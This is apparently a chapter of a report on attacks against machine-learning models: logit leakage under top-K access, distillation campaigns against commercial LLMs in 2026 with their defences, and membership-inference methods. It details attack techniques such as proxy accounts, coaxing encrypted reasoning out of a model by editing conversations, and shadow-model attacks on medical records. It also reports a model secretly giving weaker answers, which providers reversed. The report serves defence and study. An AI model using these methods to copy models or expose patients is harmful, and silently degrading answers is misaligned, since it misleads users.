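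Showing fewer scores has a more limited effect. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much an API hides when it shows logits for only the *K* most likely tokens. The attacker knows that no hidden logit is higher than the lowest one shown. If the lowest token shown is almost as likely as the top one, thousands of hidden tokens could hold most of the probability, and the attacker learns little. If it is extremely unlikely, the hidden tokens can hold only a little of the probability.

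The limit therefore protects uncertain answers better than confident ones. It also doesn't stop anyone from copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers need not close the leak. The last layer acts as a signature that customers can use to check which model they are paying for. If the logits change but the signature stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. The researchers consider these checks more valuable than keeping the hidden size secret, since knowing it wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. This is reasonable as long as the attack recovers only one layer, but a provider that closes the leak now won't have to hurry if someone finds a way to recover more.

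### Query limits and monitoring

The rate limits that ETSI suggests in provision 5.2.2-2 help most against attacks that need many queries. Recovering ada's last layer took up to 20 million queries. At a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one account would need about 55 years to make 20 million queries, but 500 accounts could do it in 40 days.

A query limit can't protect the hospital's model in the same way. A clinic limited to 20 queries a day would still have enough answers to recover the parameters by the third day, and a stricter limit would stop it from scoring its patients. If the interface returned only labels, the 2,050 queries needed would take over 100 working days, so the limit would have some effect.

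Monitoring works best when the attack looks different from normal use. Thousands of requests that repeat one short prompt with different biases are easy to notice, as are 40 patient records that each differ from an all-zero record in one feature. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often evaded the detection methods proposed so far. Combining request logs across accounts helps catch an attacker who uses many accounts, but it requires storing and comparing what all customers asked, which creates a privacy risk.

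Training with differential privacy does not replace these controls, because it protects training records, not parameters. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a useless model whose weights are all zero regardless of the training data. An attacker can learn nothing from it about anyone in the training set but can still extract the model perfectly.

The hospital group should round its answers, refuse records with impossible values and forbid extraction in its contracts with the clinics, since these measures take little effort. It should still assume that a determined clinic can recover the 41 numbers. That risk is another reason to merge the rare-disease feature into a broader one before launch.

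## Copying a model's abilities by training on its answers

A rival that can't recover a large language model's weights through its interface can still copy many of the model's abilities by distillation. The rival sends the model questions, keeps the answers and trains its own model on them. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student.

The method also has legitimate uses. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its own larger ones, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Helen Toner, who heads the Georgetown research centre CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, adds that academics often distil commercial models for research, and that most people in the field accept this as long as the result doesn't compete with the original.

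### From prompts to a trained copy

Suppose a company wants its small model, the student, to solve maths problems as well as a rival's large one, the teacher. It first chooses, say, 50,000 problems slightly harder than the student can reliably solve. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with as much of the working as the teacher shows. The working shows the student how to set up the equation, which it could hardly learn from an answer like "3 hours" alone. Many recent models write out such working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and distillers want these traces most of all.

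The company then filters what it has collected. It can check maths answers automatically, so it throws out the wrong ones, along with duplicates and refusals. The student learns to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. For an answer of *n* tokens, training tries to make this number small:

*loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)*

Here *p₁* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's first token, *p₂* is the probability it gives to the second token after seeing the first, and so on. If the student gives the teacher's "3" a probability of 0.05, that token adds 3.0 to the loss. Training changes the student's weights to raise that probability. At 0.6, the token adds only 0.5.

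This needs nothing from the teacher except text, so an operator who hides the probabilities, which slows down parameter recovery, hardly slows down distillation.

### What the student learns

In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley made early copies of ChatGPT by training open models on its answers, and described the results in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters thought the copies were about as good as ChatGPT, but they had mostly picked up its style. In targeted tests, the copies closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

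Reasoning traces changed what copying a model's abilities can achieve. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) cites a project in which a model trained on only tens of thousands of traces outperformed o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that distilled models have matched and sometimes beaten their teachers at a fraction of the cost.

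A student can beat its teacher partly because it can be trained further after distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning alone was more accurate than distillation alone in almost every case. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning was more accurate than either method alone.

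Distillation can help reinforcement learning because a model that never solves a problem has no successful attempts to learn from. Distillation might raise the model's success rate on that problem from zero to 2%, which barely changes its test score. But a model with a 2% success rate has an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts, and reinforcement learning can then make it succeed reliably. Javaheri and colleagues tested this combination only on maths and on students with at most 3 billion parameters, so the size of the benefit for a leading company's model is uncertain.

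*Hiding in Plain Sight* notes that distilled models often lose the safety training of their teachers. Distillers can filter out refusals, and a set of maths and coding problems would contain few refusals anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own experiments that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected answers contain little on those subjects, because general reasoning ability applies across subjects.

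Toner points out that distillation is only one part of a longer training process. A developer who uses it still needs chips, a base model and people who know how to train it, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough hardware to run them.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation attacks in February 2026. Google described one that involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to the national security site Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described much larger attacks, in which three Chinese companies exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access.

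That is about 670 exchanges per account. Spread over a month, it comes to 22 a day, which an office worker could easily reach. A daily limit low enough to stop such an account would also stop many paying customers.

In September, Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
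| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, and an exchange isn't always a training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

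Per-account limits would have affected these campaigns very differently. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account. With a limit of 100 a day, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts to send as many. That would have been troublesome but possible, since Anthropic had already found a single proxy network running more than 20,000. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day, which is well below that limit.

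Anthropic says that Moonshot showed Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It says DeepSeek did much the same. Xiaomi replayed its customers' saved conversations through Claude. The forwarded material included names, email addresses, company data and working passwords, so the copying exposed the private data of these companies' own customers.

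Also in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew.

The agencies said the companies used the developers' own APIs, cloud providers that host the same models, and aggregators, which offer many models through one interface and automatically obscure who is asking. They got around the ban on Chinese customers through proxies known as "transfer stations". Teams also shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, which cost less than paying for each request. When one route closed, software switched the traffic to another.

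### How much the copying contributed

The evidence that large-scale distillation took place is fairly strong. Anthropic matched internet addresses, payment methods and timing across accounts, traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and sometimes had confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. Three US agencies made similar accusations. But most of the data is private, and Anthropic is not neutral, since it competes with the companies it accuses and used its February report to argue for export controls on chips.

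The evidence on how much distillation helped is much weaker. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the "critical core" of the companies' AI development, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but measuring the data's effect would require training the same model with and without it. Toner told the Senate in April that distillation clearly helps but was unlikely to be the primary reason Chinese developers keep up. She spoke before the much larger campaigns of the summer came to light, so distillation may deserve more weight than she gave it.

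Some details of the agencies' case also need qualifying. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before GPT-5 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so neither can have helped to train the original R1, though they may have contributed to later updates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can use without a false account.

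China rejects the accusations and has promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). When the White House made a similar accusation in April, China's foreign ministry called it "slander", according to an Ars Technica report summarised by the website 4o4 AI. Javaheri and colleagues say the first allegations against DeepSeek, in 2025, were rebutted before similar ones resurfaced.

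Distillation is a legitimate technique, as Anthropic and the US agencies acknowledge. Tom's Hardware notes that critics could accuse American companies of training on pirated books and scraped articles, and it repeats a *South China Morning Post* claim that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But the more serious charges concern false identities, stolen payment cards and the secret forwarding of customers' data, which someone could object to even if they thought distillation should be free to all.

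### Finding the accounts

Identity checks are the obvious first defence. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for student, security researcher and start-up accounts, which distillers had exploited most. It later began asking for proof of identity when it saw signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans the accounts of users who don't provide it.

A provider can also refuse whole categories of customer. In September 2025, Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they were based, and put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. In the campaigns of 2026, determined companies got around the rule, though they had to pay proxies and rebuild their access each time.

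Once customers have accounts, the provider can look for suspicious behaviour. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the signs that the US agencies recommend watching for:

- use around the clock without idle periods
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost immediately
- a single subscription sending as much traffic as a large company
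- groups of accounts that behave in step
- sudden changes in identifying data

None of these signs is strong evidence of copying by itself. A small firm that translates documents overnight also uses the model around the clock, and a new customer moving from a competitor may reach its usage limit on the first day.

A single request is even weaker evidence of copying. Javaheri and colleagues note that a request for a mathematical proof could come from a researcher or from a rival collecting training data. The pattern shows up only across many requests. Anthropic describes variations of one innocent-looking prompt about data analysis arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. To detect this, a provider has to compare requests across accounts, which creates the same privacy risk as pooling logs to detect parameter recovery.

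Distillers don't need much data, so developers have to stop them quickly. Anthropic has sometimes banned accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign. At Alibaba's peak rate, a distiller could still collect about 250,000 exchanges in that time, several times the tens of thousands of traces that can train a strong student. Banning accounts one at a time is slower, so Anthropic tries to link a group of accounts to one organisation and then act against all of them.

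Providers also need to share information with each other, because distillers spread their traffic across several of them. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a warning about one customer could have exposed all three companies. In April 2026, the White House promised to share information about foreign distillation campaigns with American companies, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Lawfare's commentators doubted that the plan would worry Chinese developers. But if one provider flags an honest customer by mistake and shares the warning, that customer might lose access to several providers.

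### Making the answers less useful

Some distillers will always get through, so providers also try to limit what distillers can learn. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning traces and show customers a summary instead. The summary lets customers follow the general approach but gives a student model less to imitate.

Javaheri and colleagues tested how much protection this gives. They trained small models on approximate reasoning reconstructed from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the first two, they also compared the reconstructions with full traces. The reconstructions looked worse immediately after distillation, but the gap nearly disappeared after reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that a defence will probably fail if it reveals enough information to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

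This result is strong evidence against relying on summaries alone, but they still make the distiller do extra work. The same paper cites a finding that summaries stop models from revealing memorised passwords and API keys. Larger student models, and tasks other than maths, may also need details that a summary leaves out, but nobody has yet shown whether they do.

The US agencies recommend "targeted response changes" for suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security, these include reducing reasoning depth, giving correct information by a different route, making the style inconsistent, and switching the customer to a weaker model without saying so. Providers can alter answers more freely for confirmed attackers. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, because a test might otherwise measure the wrong model.

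Another suggested defence is differential privacy, which here means adding noise to the outputs. Enough noise to make the answers less useful as training data would also lower the quality of the answers themselves. The usual guarantee also covers only single records, while someone distilling the model wants an ability that shows up in thousands of answers.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider hides in the text and can test for later. In one common design, the previous word determines a secret division of the vocabulary into two halves, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7. If a text contains 140, the excess is almost six times the usual variation and very unlikely to be chance. Watermarks could help to prove that a training set came from a particular model, but they don't prevent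 copying. Javaheri and colleagues note that rephrasing the text often removes such patterns, and a distiller can have another model do the rephrasing.

The best-known research defence goes further and tries to make the text itself worse for training student models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) adjusts the teacher's probability for each possible next token, favouring tokens that would harm a student trained on them but that the teacher might plausibly have chosen anyway. The strength of this adjustment can be varied. At the same teacher accuracy, the method harmed students significantly more than making the teacher's choices more random.

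Javaheri and colleagues later tested the method at three strengths, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on traces from the two weaker settings did almost as well as a student trained on normal traces. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the students, and it left the teacher too weak to be of use to paying customers.

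The other problem is that people have to read the output. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found traces that switched language halfway through an English question or contained meaningless fragments, even when the final answer was right, and proposes a method that produces cleaner traces. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* instead rewords the trace after the teacher has finished, so the answer doesn't suffer. This method was tested on students with up to 32 billion parameters, far more than in most earlier work. But Javaheri and colleagues found that previous studies had all measured students straight after distillation, so the reformulation results don't show whether the protection survives further training.

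### Anthropic's October figures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%.

The new methods mainly protect reasoning traces. Claude's reasoning passes between the customer's software and Anthropic in encrypted form, so that a long conversation can continue where it left off. Attackers had found ways to make Claude reveal it, for example by editing earlier parts of the conversation. API accounts created since August 31 cannot make such edits with certain models, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. On several recent models, Claude can read back a piece of reasoning only for the account that created it or a linked account, according to Anthropic's developer guidance. A two-stage classifier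 also blocks requests that try to extract reasoning, and customers who keep trying get tighter limits.

Anthropic found that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted on its platform fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of the previous level. On some days the number was too small to measure, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

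The figure covers only the extraction Anthropic recognises, so if distillers switched to a technique that its classifier missed, extraction would appear to have fallen. It also leaves out distillers who moved to another provider, or who trained on Claude's visible answers and summaries, which Javaheri and colleagues found to be enough for small models. Even a large reduction may leave enough data to be useful. If a campaign the size of Alibaba's shrank by 99%, about 1.5 million exchanges would remain.

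Still, a fall of this size within weeks is better than earlier defences achieved, and it makes the most valuable data harder to obtain. Anthropic expects a permanent contest between its defences and attempts to get around them. CNN Chile reports that the company had not yet seen a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences, so they may still face harder attacks.

### What honest users pay

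The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its new safeguards below 0.1%. At that rate, a provider that checked 10 million legitimate requests could still wrongly block up to 10,000. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that an honest customer can therefore be charged for a request that was wrongly blocked. Some developers have had to rewrite software that edited earlier parts of conversations, and Anthropic gave up the revenue from trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

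Users complain most when the provider hides what it is doing. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model passed suspected distillation requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. But when users asked for help with developing frontier AI models, Anthropic limited the quality of the answers without telling them. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage from the model's documentation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Fortune (2026) reported critics' objection that people expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them it won't.

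Anthropic gave in within days. It kept the restriction but made the switch to the weaker model visible, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It also apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" (The Next Web, 2026).

The episode bears on the agencies' advice to weaken suspects' answers without telling them. Secrecy helps because a distiller who knows about the switch can discard the weaker answers or open another account. But the provider will sometimes suspect the wrong person, and an engineer who unknowingly receives a subtly worse answer may build something on it. If notified, the engineer could complain or check the work elsewhere. A reasonable compromise would be for the provider to tell users about the switch when they are only under suspicion, and to alter answers secretly only after tying an account to a confirmed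 campaign.

Switching models visibly also has drawbacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of long tasks in which Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and passed work to Opus 4.8 partway through. Cybersecurity and biology filters caused this, but a distillation filter could distort a test in the same way because evaluators, like distillers, send many similar prompts in a short time. Providers can register evaluators in advance and exempt them from the switch.

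A smaller company, such as one that sells a chatbot for tax advisers, can't implement most of these defences. It can still forbid distillation in its terms, verify business customers, give new accounts low usage limits, leave reasoning traces out of its API responses, and check weekly for groups of accounts that send similar prompts. These steps inconvenience honest customers very little. If the company rents its underlying model from a larger provider, it should also ask what that provider monitors and whom to contact if the provider blocks its account by mistake.

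### Logs bought from legitimate users

The account checks can only catch a distiller that queries the model itself, but a distiller can also buy the answers. Anthropic found that SenseTime, one of the seven companies it accused in September, had trained on conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors. People had used Claude through other companies' apps or routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them. The original users were often real people with ordinary questions, so their traffic would not look like an attack.

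According to the same report, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic inferred that the service was meant to collect the conversations that passed through it.

The provider's best remaining protection is to keep valuable material out of the logs. Encrypting the reasoning helps, because a buyer who has only the transcript can't read the reasoning or have Claude read it back from a different account, though the visible answers and any summaries remain readable. A provider can also ban the sale of conversations in its contracts with resellers and app makers, and give each of them slightly different watermarks so that it can trace a leaked collection. But a proxy running on stolen accounts has signed no such contract, and its customers may not know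 that anyone is keeping a copy of what they type.

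## Finding out whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It can harm the people whose records the developer used, whereas copying a model harms its owner.

The danger is greatest when everyone in the training set has the same illness, and an attacker may need only ordinary details about a person to test whether their record was included. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that helps choose the dose of a medicine for one disease. If an HIV clinic trained such a model on its own patients, an employer could use an applicant's age, weight and blood results from a routine check-up to find out that the applicant has HIV. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) points to medical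 studies that compare people who have a disease with people who don't, where knowing which group someone was in reveals whether they have the disease.

People can also use a model to learn about patients whose records were not in its training data. If it shows that smokers return to hospital more often, anyone can apply that finding to any smoker. Shokri and colleagues argue that no developer can prevent this and still have a useful model. Membership inference measures only the extra risk that people take on by letting a developer train on their data.

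### The loss threshold

Training lowers the loss, the measure of error that also appears in distillation, so a model often has a lower loss on its training examples than on new ones. For a single prediction:

*loss = −log(probability the model gave to the correct answer)*

For a patient who came back within 30 days, the loss is 0.11 if the model predicted a risk of 0.9 and 1.31 if it predicted 0.27. The simplest attack, which takes one query per record, picks a cut-off and treats every record with a lower loss as a member of the training data.

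How well an attacker can tell whether a record was in the training data depends on overfitting, which is the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Yeom and colleagues measured the attacker's advantage as the share of training records flagged as members minus the share of other records flagged as members. They showed that this advantage grows with the gap and in some cases is directly proportional to it. However, a small gap does not guarantee safety. Yeom and colleagues also altered a training algorithm so that an attacker could determine exact membership from the finished model's answers, with very little loss of accuracy. A hospital that sends its records to an outside firm for training therefore can't rule out a leak by checking that the model performs well on new patients.

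The attack's main weakness is that some records are easy to predict. A healthy 25-year-old who stayed one night after a minor operation will almost certainly not be readmitted, so the loss is low whether or not the hospital trained the model on that patient's record.

### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues replaced the fixed cut-off with an attack model that learns to tell, from a model's answers, whether a record was in its training data. The attacker first gathers records similar to the target's training data and trains several "shadow" models on them, preferably with the same commercial service that produced the target. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, so they can query it with some that did and some that didn't, and label the answers "in" or "out". They train the attack model on these labelled answers, then send the record in question to the target and pass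 the answer to the attack model.

An attacker without records similar to the training data can sometimes generate them. One method starts with random values, changes a few at a time and keeps the changes that make the target model more confident. The resulting records tend to resemble the training data.

The researchers tested the attack on public records of hospital stays in Texas. They used Google's service to train a target model on 10,000 stays to predict which of 100 procedures a patient had undergone, then built ten shadow models. The target model was right for about 66% of its training records and 51% of new ones. Half of the records used to test the attack were members of the training data, so guessing would have been right half the time. For half of the procedures, more than 70% of the records the attack classified as members were members, and for over 20 procedures the figure was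 above 85%.

Models of shopping habits leaked more. The attack's median result across shopping styles was 94% against a model trained with Google's service, and 90% when the attackers had only invented records to work with. It was 74% against a model trained with Amazon's service on the same data, so the choice of supplier affected the leak, though customers could not see why.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

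Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with the problem of easy records by asking what score each record would get if the developer had trained on it, and what it would get otherwise. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record and half without, and turns each one's probability for the correct answer into a score:

*s = log(p / (1 − p))*

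The scores in each half roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker calculates the average *m* and the spread (standard deviation) *d* for each half, then compares the two curves at the score that the real model gives:

*ratio = N(s; m_in, d_in) / N(s; m_out, d_out)*

*N(s; m, d) = e^(−(s − m)² / 2d²) / (d√(2π))*

A high ratio means the score is much more typical of models that trained on the record.

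Suppose the hospital group replaces its 41-number model with a neural network large enough to memorise individual patients. The network gives two patients' true outcomes a probability of 0.95 each, which is a score of 2.94. For an ordinary patient, the shadow models' scores average 3.0 with the record and 2.9 without it, with a spread of 0.5 in both cases. The ratio is almost exactly 1, so the score gives almost no evidence about membership. For a patient with a rare combination of illnesses, the scores average 3.0 with a spread of 0.5 if the models trained on the record, and 1.0 with a spread of 1.0 if they didn't. The ratio is about 13, so the score is much more likely if the record was in the training data. A loss threshold would give the same answer for both patients, because their losses are the same.

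The same shadow models can be used to test every record, because each one trains on a random half of the data. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their tests. One of their image models took six minutes to train, so 256 would take about 26 hours on a single machine. A version that needs less computation trains shadow models only on data without the record, then checks whether the real model's score for the record is unusually high compared with theirs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack with the same number of shadow models.

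### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers used to report an attack's accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues showed why this is a poor measure. Against a model that recognises small photographs, the loss threshold was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which the attack should identify as members most reliably, only 48% were members. Nearly all of the attack's success came from recognising non-members, which have a high loss.

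"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends fixing a low false-positive rate, the share of records outside the training data that an attack wrongly flags as members, and reporting the true-positive rate, the share of members it correctly flags. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss-threshold attack found 0.0% of members and the likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4%. Their average accuracies were much closer, at 59.4% and 63.8%.

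Suppose an attacker has a leaked file of health records and wants to know which of the people in it were among the 20,000 patients in the training set of the hospital's network. One possible attack flags 1% of members and 0.1% of non-members, and another flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Flags that are right: 20,000 members, 20,000 others | Flags that are right: 20,000 members, 180,000 others |
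|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 1% of members, 0.1% of others | 50.45% | 91% (200 of 220) | 53% (200 of 380) |
| Flags 60% of members, 40% of others | 60% | 60% (12,000 of 20,000) | 14% (12,000 of 84,000) |

The cautious attack's average accuracy is barely better than a coin toss, but the attack is far more dangerous to the 200 patients it finds, because the attacker has good reason to believe each result.

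The share of correct flags drops from 91% to 53% because the number of people the attack could wrongly flag grows ninefold while the number of members stays the same. The model and the attack are unchanged. With 1.98 million non-members, the attack would wrongly flag 1,980 of them, and only 9% of its flags would be right. A claim that an attack is "91% reliable" therefore means little without the share of members among the records tested. An attacker who already suspects a particular person starts with better odds than one searching a whole city.

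False positives can also hurt people. An employer who rejects every applicant whom the attack links to the HIV clinic will also reject those linked by mistake.

### Text from pretraining

Developers pretrain a language model on a huge, mixed collection of text, then fine-tune it on smaller, selected sets. Attacks that test whether a text was in the training data usually start from the model's average loss over the text's tokens, so they need the token probabilities, which many APIs don't provide. Several methods adjust for texts that are easy to predict. One compares the loss with how much zlib, a common compression library, can shrink the text. Another, Min-K%, uses only the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict, because a model can predict the end of a common phrase such as "once upon a time" without having trained on the text.

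*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested these methods across model sizes and kinds of text. It found that most barely outperformed random guessing, according to *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), although some had appeared to work well by 2024.

Much of the earlier attacks' success came from flaws in their test sets. A popular one, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages from after 2023 as non-members. A program can separate the two groups by looking for recent dates, without querying any model. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that such "blind" classifiers outperformed the best reported attacks on several published test sets.

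The poor results did not show whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked too little. Stronger attacks need shadow models, and few researchers can afford to train hundreds of language models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 shadow models at a time.

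AUC measures the attack's success as the chance that it gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. When the models were trained in the usual way, on each text once, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's was only 0.553. The attack worked better when training texts were repeated. One model's AUC was 0.620 after a single pass through its data, while the same design trained twice on half as much data reached 0.744. Texts used late in training were easier to identify, which suggests that models partly forget the early ones.

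The scores also varied with chance, and training again with the texts in a different order often changed whether a particular text was judged to be in the training data. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts, 713 were in the training data, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them with meaningful probability. It can therefore be possible to detect that a text was used in training even when the model does not reproduce it.

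### A test with a nearly identical model

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure what one document does to a model of realistic size. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and data order of its OLMo 2 models, so the researchers could repeat a 50-billion-token stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter version with some documents of their own swapped in. They had sorted these documents into 7,814 pairs matched in source, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. They then compared the result with the institute's original model, which was trained without the inserted documents.

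For documents new to the model, a single exposure raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average. Comparing the two models gave an AUC of 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the attack found only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If one in ten candidate documents were in the training data, only 30% of those the attack flagged would be correctly identified. Adjusting for the difficulty of each token and setting a separate cut-off for each source raised the share of inserted documents found to 31.4% at the same false-positive rate, and 78% of the flagged documents would then be correctly identified. The researchers added these refinements after fixing their original plan, so the higher figure needs to be replicated on other models.

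No real attacker has an exact twin, but a model retrained from the published recipe with the data in a different order kept 92% of the twin's advantage over guessing. Without any model for comparison, the attacks stayed within 0.07 of chance. Keeping the recipe and data private therefore makes membership inference considerably harder.

Repetition again strengthened the effect, which grew almost in proportion to the number of copies for research papers inserted up to 32 times. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack detected most of these papers once the model had seen them four to eight times. Documents inserted early in the stage kept about a fifth of their peak effect at the end. Later fine-tuning left 89% of the average effect in place, so developers can't rely on it to erase the evidence.

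The average also hides large differences between kinds of text. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, ran 18 attacks on four sizes of OLMo 2, with members and non-members matched in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. The best AUC was 0.68, and the old zlib method did as well as any newer one. The more effective attacks averaged 0.86 on purpose-built maths problems but 0.59 on everything else. Ordinary web pages about maths were no easier to detect than other text, and the number of copies did not explain the difference.

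When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups, the results changed unpredictably. On web pages about maths, the AUC of the plain loss method rose by 0.29, while that of zlib fell by 0.31. A badly built test can therefore miss a real leak or indicate one that doesn't exist.

### Fine-tuning data and documents supplied at run time

Fine-tuning data should be easier to detect than pretraining data, because there is usually less of it and the model may be trained on it several times. The attacker may also be able to download the original model and look for texts that the fine-tuned version predicts unexpectedly well by comparison. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) makes this comparison only on tokens that the model predicts poorly, where memorising a record should make the most difference.

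The size of the dataset has a large effect on how well a record can be detected. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples and on 100,000. Without a second model for comparison, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.80 on the smaller set and 0.50, which is chance, on the larger. Comparison with a suitable base model raised these to 0.83 and 0.73.

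They also trained a model the way large developers do, on over 2 million question-and-answer pairs and then in two further stages. The best attack that used no second model averaged 0.529, about the same as blind classifiers that only read the text. As a check, they ran an attack on two groups of texts, questions and programming tasks, neither of which the model had seen. It still scored 0.908, purely because the groups differed in subject.

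The hospital group is more exposed. If it fine-tuned a language model on its 20,000 records over several passes, its situation would be closer to the experiment with 10,000 examples than to a large developer's. Reassuring results from big commercial models don't apply to it.

These experiments give little information about the rarest leaks. *WildTrace* has 250 non-members for each task, so wrongly flagging one of them gives a false-positive rate of 0.4%, and the test cannot measure leakage at the 0.1% rate that Carlini and colleagues recommend. A hospital that wants to measure leakage at that rate needs to keep at least several thousand records out of training.

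A system can also use documents without training on them. When a hospital chatbot looks up a patient's letter, software copies the text into the model's input and the weights don't change. The methods above rely on traces in the weights, so they don't apply. An attacker instead has to find out whether the letter is in the collection that the chatbot searches, and the obvious way is to ask the chatbot about a detail that appears only in the letter.

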